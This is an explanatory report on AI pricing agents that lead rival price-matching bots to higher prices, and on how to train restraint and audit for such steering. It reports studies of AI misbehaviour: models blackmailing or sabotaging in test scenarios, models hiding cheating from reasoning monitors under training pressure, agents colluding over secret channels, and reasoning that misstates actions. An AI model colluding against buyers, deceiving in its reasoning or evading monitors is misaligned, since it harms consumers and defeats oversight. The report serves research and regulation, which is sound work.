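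This fails when the other agent responds before the round ends. Suppose the map agent sets its price once an hour and the bot matches it after 15 minutes. The bot's new price applies for the other 45 minutes, so it affects the agent's profit for that hour, and the agent leads both prices up to about $5.33. If the agent sets its price once a day, both prices reach $5.97.

Counting only immediate profit also removes every other reason to plan ahead. For instance, the agent would have no reason to offer a low introductory price to win regular customers. A path-specific objective can preserve that reason.

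#### What the agent gives up

These methods suit bargaining badly because bargaining consists largely of influencing the other side's next offer. When the supplier's agent faces the hospital's purchasing script, the result depends on the default the developer chooses. If the default freezes the script's offer at its opening $60, the agent has no reason to wait and accepts, making $10 a crate instead of the $30 it would have made by settling at $80. If the default instead has the offer rising by $4 a round, following the script's timetable, waiting no longer counts as influence, and the agent holds out for $100, the most the script can pay.

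An agent that ignores its influence also can't build cooperation by returning favours. Zhou and colleagues trained agents called Reciprocators to do this. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much another agent has helped or harmed it, minus the help or harm it has given back. At each step it receives an extra reward:

extra reward = balance × effect of its own action on the other agent

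The Reciprocator gains by helping the other agent when the balance is positive and by harming it when the balance is negative. The other agent therefore learns that it benefits from helping. Zhou and colleagues report that this led purely self-interested learners to behave in mutually beneficial ways. By contrast, an agent that treated the other player's choice as fixed would defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

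Losing this ability is harmful between a courier and a warehouse, but perhaps not between competing sellers. A higher price at one map site increases sales at the other, so a Reciprocator would have a reason to reciprocate by raising its own price, and buyers would pay more. A developer could limit the harm by removing only the path through competitors' prices, leaving the agent free to cooperate with suppliers and couriers.

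### Choosing practice partners and inputs

Tran and Yu's models picked up different habits from different training bots, so a developer might try to teach restraint by choosing the bots carefully. But training against a wide variety of bots would backfire if profit were still the only reward, because with practice the agent would get better at recognising which bots will follow its price. For example, if some bots match the agent's price and others never change theirs, the agent could learn to try $6 for one round and stay there only if the bot follows.

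The developer would therefore have to count buyers' losses in the agent's score, or freeze the bots' responses, throughout this training. Varying the bots' pricing rules could then help the agent's restraint carry over from one rule to another. Some bots might match the agent's price, with or without a ceiling, while others undercut it by different amounts or charge a percentage of it.

The agent also needs to practise with rising costs. If every price increase in training led to a penalty, the agent might learn never to raise its price, and would sell at a loss when its supplier charged more.

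Even then, an agent might hold back only against bots that resemble its practice partners. Tran and Yu found a similar limit with price wars. Their agents learned to wage them after the researchers forced some price wars during training, but in three of the four runs they did so mostly in situations like the forced ones.

Hiding rivals' prices is easier, and it lowered prices when Bichler and colleagues paired language models with each other. But it offers little protection when the rival is a price-matching bot, because the agent can find the monopoly price from its own profits alone.

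Hiding sellers' prices from their rivals could even harm buyers, because sellers can use those prices to compete. Bichler and colleagues tested every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms in a market with identical goods. When both sellers used full-information learners, which rely on seeing the rival's price, prices became competitive within 10,000 rounds. When neither did, this took a median of 600,000 rounds. At one round every 15 minutes, those periods would be three and a half months and 17 years.

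### Stating the rule in words

A firm could also instruct a language model that sets its prices to charge whatever it would charge if the rival's price were going to stay the same. The instruction takes a minute to add, and Fish and colleagues found that a sentence or two can noticeably change an agent's prices. But in the map market it would cost the firm $4 a day in profit, which gives the firm a reason to remove it. For restraint to survive a change of instructions, the developer has to train it into the model.

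Some developers already train models on written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* introduces a document that details the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude might not always live up to it. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the 20,000-word text in supervised learning, where a model imitates example answers, and in reinforcement learning.

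A general principle against harming third parties would not be enough for a pricing agent. Like the candidate test, the principle would have to distinguish leading a bot from passing on a higher cost, and still let the courier's agent book quiet loading slots.

#### Examples of good behaviour, and reasons for it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a model to behave well, though not in pricing. The tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

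| Training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists temptation in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with answers that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Claude advises users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

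Showing the model the right action did little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the action helped much more. The advice examples, in which Claude never faced a dilemma itself, worked just as well with a small fraction of the text. The model trained on them also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations similar to the tests improved scores on the tests but not on separate audits.

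The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misbehaviour went back up to 19 per cent. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also affect what a model learns later. Two models given the same later training could adopt different values if they had first trained on different descriptions of good behaviour.

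A developer could write similar examples about steering. In one, a shop owner asks whether to raise a price because a rival's bot will follow, and the model explains who would pay for it. In another, an owner whose costs have gone up asks about the same increase, and the model does not object. Together, the examples would teach the model to distinguish raising a price to steer a rival's bot from raising it to cover higher costs, a distinction that a general rule about harm misses.

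Such training might still fail to carry over to pricing, because nothing in the task signals an ethical choice. Blackmail is easy to recognise as wrong, but a pricing agent just picks one number after another, and each buyer loses only a few dollars.

#### How far such training carries over

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. In the study, AI agents designed training against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, one problem at a time. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But these problems already had public tests to train against, and a developer would need equally good tests for steering.

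Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The more cautious view seems safer for pricing, because pricing looks so unlike the dilemmas in Kutasov and colleagues' examples. Training on reasons is still the better choice for an agent that will meet unfamiliar bots, but a developer shouldn't assume that the training has worked because the agent gives good advice about pricing.

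#### Why penalising the agent's notes could backfire

Many language-model agents write down their reasoning, but penalising them for mentioning a plan to lead a rival may teach them to hide the plan rather than drop it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run in which the reward also depended on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less common, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning cheating about as often as before.

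Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The Q-learners showed that a pricing agent can steer its rival without writing about it. If a developer penalises the notes but still rewards only profit, the agent will probably never mention the bot and still charge $6.

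## Testing whether an agent exploits predictable rules

If a map site's pricing agent charges $6 and never mentions the other site's price-matching bot, a tester who reads only the agent's notes will find nothing wrong. Checking prices isn't enough either, because both sites can end up at $6 for several reasons. The agent may be setting a price it expects the bot to match, or the two sites may be enforcing the price on each other. The agent may also be acting out of habit, or have misjudged how customers react to prices.

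These causes can be hard to tell apart. Two of the small models that Tran and Yu trained against bots charged 2.00, although only one of them matched price cuts. Both still charged 2.00 when the researchers put them in the same market.

An agent that misjudges a market can also appear to collude. Tran and Yu had pairs of language models trade an asset whose value they learned before other traders did. Such a trader should place larger orders when more people are trading, because the other trades hide them. Qwen3-8B hardly changed the size of its orders, so two copies of it looked far too competitive in a quiet market and more restrained than a cartel in a busy one.

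### Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market

Tran and Yu designed an audit to find out whether anyone is enforcing a high price. It has four steps:

1. Pause a simulated market and copy it, including both agents' histories and notes.
2. In the copy, replace one agent's next price with a lower one, such as 10 per cent less.
3. Run both markets for several more rounds with the same random draws.
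4. Compare the other agent's prices in the two markets, and check whether the price cut paid off.

Because the random draws are the same, the two markets stay nearly identical until the price cut changes what the agents see.

In one session, two GPT-5.2 agents settled at a price of 1.81 for something that cost 1 to supply. Tran and Yu's test cuts one agent's price by 10 per cent, to 1.63, in a copy of the session. If the other agent matches the cut, its next price is 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, which they score as a response of 1. A seller that cares only about its current profit would also lower its price, by about 43 per cent of the cut at these prices, which is a response of 0.43. They therefore call a response punishment only when it is clearly larger than that and the cut doesn't raise the profit of the agent that made it. GPT-5.2 matched the cuts in full.

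#### Checking the audit itself

Tran and Yu also ran *placebos*, agents that have no reason to collude. In one, they restarted the GPT-5.2 session with the same prices and notes but told the agents to maximise only their current profit. The notes still contained a rule to match any price cut, but the response fell to 0.40. The full match therefore depended on the agent caring about future profits.

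Changing the currency unit can reveal that an agent sets its price by habit. If every price and cost becomes ten times larger, an enforced price should too. Microsoft's Phi-4 charged a price 85 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level in the original units, but slightly less than the competitive price in the new ones, so its high price depended on the particular numbers in the prompt.

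Finally, the researchers checked that the audit detected agents known to punish price cuts. Q-learners trained against each other responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large. Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer any cut with a round at the competitive price, responded with a cut 1.72 times as large.

The audit can miss a strategy that punishes only large or repeated price cuts. The cost of cutting is also weak evidence by itself, because the cuts lost about as much against the short-sighted GPT-5.2 as against the original. A tester can't copy a live shop and its customers. Tran and Yu suggest using a replica of the market, or forcing price cuts in some real markets and comparing those markets with similar ones, though the results would be less precise.

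### Why a test for punishment misses a leader

If a tester ran this audit on the map sites when both charge $6, the bot would match a forced price cut, but a leader like Wang and colleagues' Q-learner would stay at $6. The tester would correctly conclude that only the bot punishes price cuts, but would not learn which site had raised the price.

Forcing a price increase instead shows whether an agent can be led, though this too is a test of the follower. Tran and Yu's Q-learners, for example, cut their own prices when a rival raised its price, so a seller could hardly lead them to higher prices that way.

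Standard definitions of collusion have the same gap. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) proposed a general definition for learning agents. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes its main elements as a secret agreement, an intention to collude, and a benefit to the members at other people's expense. When one map site leads a matching bot, only the third is present, because the sites have no agreement and the bot has no intentions.

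*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) also gives the definition a weak and a strong form. The weak form depends only on the payoffs, whatever the agents intended. Leading the bot would probably qualify if buyers count as participants, because both sellers gain and buyers lose. The strong form also requires a Nash equilibrium. The map sites don't meet this requirement, because with the leader's price fixed at $6, the bot's owner could make $40.50 a day by charging $4.50, instead of $36 by matching.

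*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion as behavior in which the agents punish any member that deviates and a third party ends up worse off than in the Nash equilibrium. Map buyers are certainly worse off, but the leader never punishes the bot, so this isn't collusion under that definition either.

### A proposed test for leading

The parts of Tran and Yu's audit can be rearranged to test for leading. This test is proposed, not established, and the results for the map sites are calculations.

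The simplest test runs the agent twice, with both sites starting at $4. In the first run the bot matches the agent's price, and in the second it stays at $4 whatever the agent does. A leader ends up at $6 in the first run and $4 in the second. Buyers' surplus is $28 a day lower in the first run than in the second.

But this version would also flag some innocent agents. Suppose the agent doesn't try to lead, but its costs have risen by $1 a download. If the bot's price is fixed at $4, the agent charges $4.50. If the bot instead matches the agent's price, its move to $4.50 makes a slightly higher price worthwhile for the agent, and both sites end up at $4.67. The 17-cent difference is the agent's ordinary reaction to a more expensive rival.

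A better version records the bot's prices in the first run and replays them in the second. The agent then faces the same rival prices both times, but in the second run it can't influence them. The agent with higher costs charges $4.67 in both runs. The leader charges $6 in the first run but $4.50 in the second, because raising its own price no longer raises the bot's. The $1.50 difference measures how much the leader's price depends on the bot's response.

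Comparing buyers' surplus in those two runs would understate the harm, because the replayed price of $6 is also a result of leading. The tester needs a third run that replaces the tested agent with a simple one that maximises only its current profit, while the bot responds as usual. Both sites then stay at $4, and comparing buyers' surplus with this run shows the full loss of $28. If buyers lose nothing by this comparison, the agent may be steering the bot harmlessly, as the courier's agent steers the warehouse's program.

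Bichler and colleagues ran a test close to this one. Their language-model agent kept its price high against an undercutting bot, but not against a rival with a fixed high price.

A tester could distinguish between the four explanations for a $6 price by combining the replay with Tran and Yu's checks. The table shows what the tester should find in the map market if the agent has time to adjust to each change.

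| Why the agent charges $6 | Does it follow a forced cut by its rival? | Its price when the rival's prices are replayed | Its price when all money amounts are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is leading a matching bot | No | $4.50 | $60 |
| It and its rival enforce the price on each other | Yes | $4.50 | $60 |
| It always charges $6 out of habit | No | $6 | $6 |
| It thinks customers barely react to prices | Slightly | About $6 | About $60 |

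#### What could go wrong

The agent must be able to detect that the bot has stopped responding. A Q-learner that has finished training would keep charging $6 during the replay, because its table still contains the profits it earned when the bot followed. The tester would have to let it keep learning, or train a fresh copy against the replayed prices. Trained language models may also need more training, since Tran and Yu's models often kept their old prices when they were paired with a new rival.

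The test can also flag the wrong seller. If the fast map site used Brown and MacKay's percentage rule and a tester replayed its prices, the slow site would cut its price from about $5.45 to $4.23 and look like the leader. So the tester needs to check whether the rival's owner chose that rule in order to push prices up.

Replaying offers wouldn't catch an agent that waits out a scripted negotiator. The hospital's purchasing script raises its offers on a timetable whatever the supplier does, so the replay would be identical to the original run. Freezing the offer at $60 would show that the supplier was waiting for a higher one, but almost any competent negotiator would wait too.

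The wording of a test can also affect the result. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* describes games in which language models could accept a secret tool that gave them an advantage over other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused when the description called the tool secret and unfair, and it still refused when only the statement about unfairness was removed. When the adversarial language was removed too, the model accepted one of the two tools every time and the other about half the time. A pricing test that described high prices in hostile terms could similarly make an agent look more restrained than it would be in a real shop.

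An agent could also pass by ignoring its competitors. To rule this out, the tester could add a run in which the rival cuts its price to $3 and keeps it there. A competitive agent should lower its price to about $3.75.

### Checking for missed profits

A regulator could also test a seller using data that the seller's own algorithm collects. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test of the seller's *regret*, which is the extra profit it could have made by charging different prices, taking its rivals' prices as given. An algorithm that sets nearly the best price for current conditions can pass, but one that has colluded on a high price can't.

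This test suits steering better than a test for punishment does. When both map sites charged $6, each could have made $4.50 more a day by cutting its price to $4.50 while the other stayed at $6, so both would fail the test. The leader can't defend itself by pointing out that the bot would have matched the cut, because the calculation holds the bot's price fixed. The test would also catch the bot's owner, which is roughly what Schwartz's proposed duty of care is meant to do.

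The test would miss some sellers that charge high prices. For example, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' no-regret learner would pass. Its rival would fail, because the rival could have made far more by always pricing just below the learner.

A follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), makes the audit more practical by dropping the requirement that algorithms give every possible price some chance of being used. That requirement would sometimes have forced sellers to charge prices they expected to be bad. But in the paper's experiments, a regulator who knew very little about a seller's costs could miss prices above the competitive level. In the map market, for example, $6 would be the competitive price if each download cost the sites $3, so a regulator who can't rule out that cost can't show that either site is charging too much.

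### Judging agents by what they write

Reading an agent's messages or reasoning is easier than rerunning a market. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well messages predict actions. They gave groups of language-model agents shared tasks, such as dividing up software work or arranging transfers between hospitals, and let some agents talk on a secret channel. They then compared each group's result with what it achieves when nobody colludes, and separately had a language model judge from the messages whether the agents were colluding.

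Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude when they had a secret channel, even without instructions to do so. But measuring collusion by messages and by actions often gave different results. Some agents planned to collude and then chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Someone who read only the messages would have wrongly accused these agents and missed others that acted collusively without showing it in their messages.

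Applying this method to prices would take care because it compares actions with a goal that the whole group is supposed to share. If a tester used the sellers' joint profit as that goal, $6 would be the ideal price for the map sites, so the tester would have to include buyers' surplus in the goal. The definition also requires at least two agents working together, so it doesn't cover a lone agent steering a bot.

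In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared the causes that pricing agents mentioned in their written reasoning with the patterns in their prices and sales. They did this for each of nine language models in markets with two sellers, and for eight of those models in markets with three. They also checked whether agents that wrote about cooperating then charged more than their rivals' last prices.

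| Model | Gain in profit, two sellers | Gain in profit, three sellers | Did its reasoning match its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 36% | Accurate about cooperating, less accurate about what moved its prices |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 27% | Most accurate about what moved its prices, less accurate about cooperating |

In the table, 0 per cent is the competitive profit and 100 per cent is the monopoly profit. Across models, accurate reasoning had no clear relationship with high profits. An auditor who investigated only agents with misleading explanations could easily overlook GPT-5.

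Lee and Park conclude that monitoring agents' reasoning can't serve as the only safeguard. Their results support that but don't show that monitoring is useless, since Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have spotted the Claude models' cooperation from the text. The three-seller results come from only six runs per model and vary widely. Tran and Yu point out that sellers' prices move together even when each seller is only maximising its current profit, so a pattern linking two sellers' prices isn't evidence of collusion.

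Agents may also leave no evidence in their transcripts. In one environment that Rose and colleagues studied, only 2 of 229 collusive episodes mentioned the coordination in the transcript. The researchers instead trained detectors on the models' internal activity, which separated collusive from honest games of blackjack almost perfectly, even though the players' public signals looked innocent. The detectors worked less well when agents colluded without being instructed to. They also require access to the model's internal activity, and they detect signs of group collusion, which a single agent steering others might not show.

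### Checks that don't need access to the model

A firm that rents a pricing agent from a developer can run the replay test without seeing how the agent works, by supplying the rival's prices and recording the agent's. This needn't be expensive. Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 experiments, including the forced price cuts, cost $109. The results are noisier with a rented model because the firm can't fully control the random draws. When Tran and Yu compared copies without forcing any change, they got identical answers in 94 to 98 per cent of cases on their own machines, but only 23 to 45 per cent through OpenAI's service.

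A regulator usually has even less information. Lee and Park suggest looking for prices that stay above the competitive level, or for profit margins that rise as a market becomes more concentrated. But they warn that these checks need data on the whole market and may not reveal which agent is responsible. A regulator with detailed price records could also look for repeated price increases that lose money until a rival follows, similar to those in the FTC's account of Project Nessie.

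Breakdowns in pricing software provide a natural replay test. Suppose the map bot stops updating for a day while both sites charge $6. A leader that notices should cut its price to $4.50, while a site that charges $6 because of high costs should keep its price the same. Musolff used such failures to measure how competitors react to a price reset. A regulator could instead look at how the leading seller reacts when its follower stops responding.

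A marketplace could run the same test deliberately. It could take a thousand products on which one seller's bot follows another seller's price and, with the bot owners' consent, freeze the bots' prices on a random half for a week. If the leading sellers cut their prices mainly on the products with frozen bot prices, the bots' responses had been keeping prices up. In the map market, buyers would gain about $11 a day during the trial, less than half of the $28 that leading costs them, because the frozen bot would still be charging $6.
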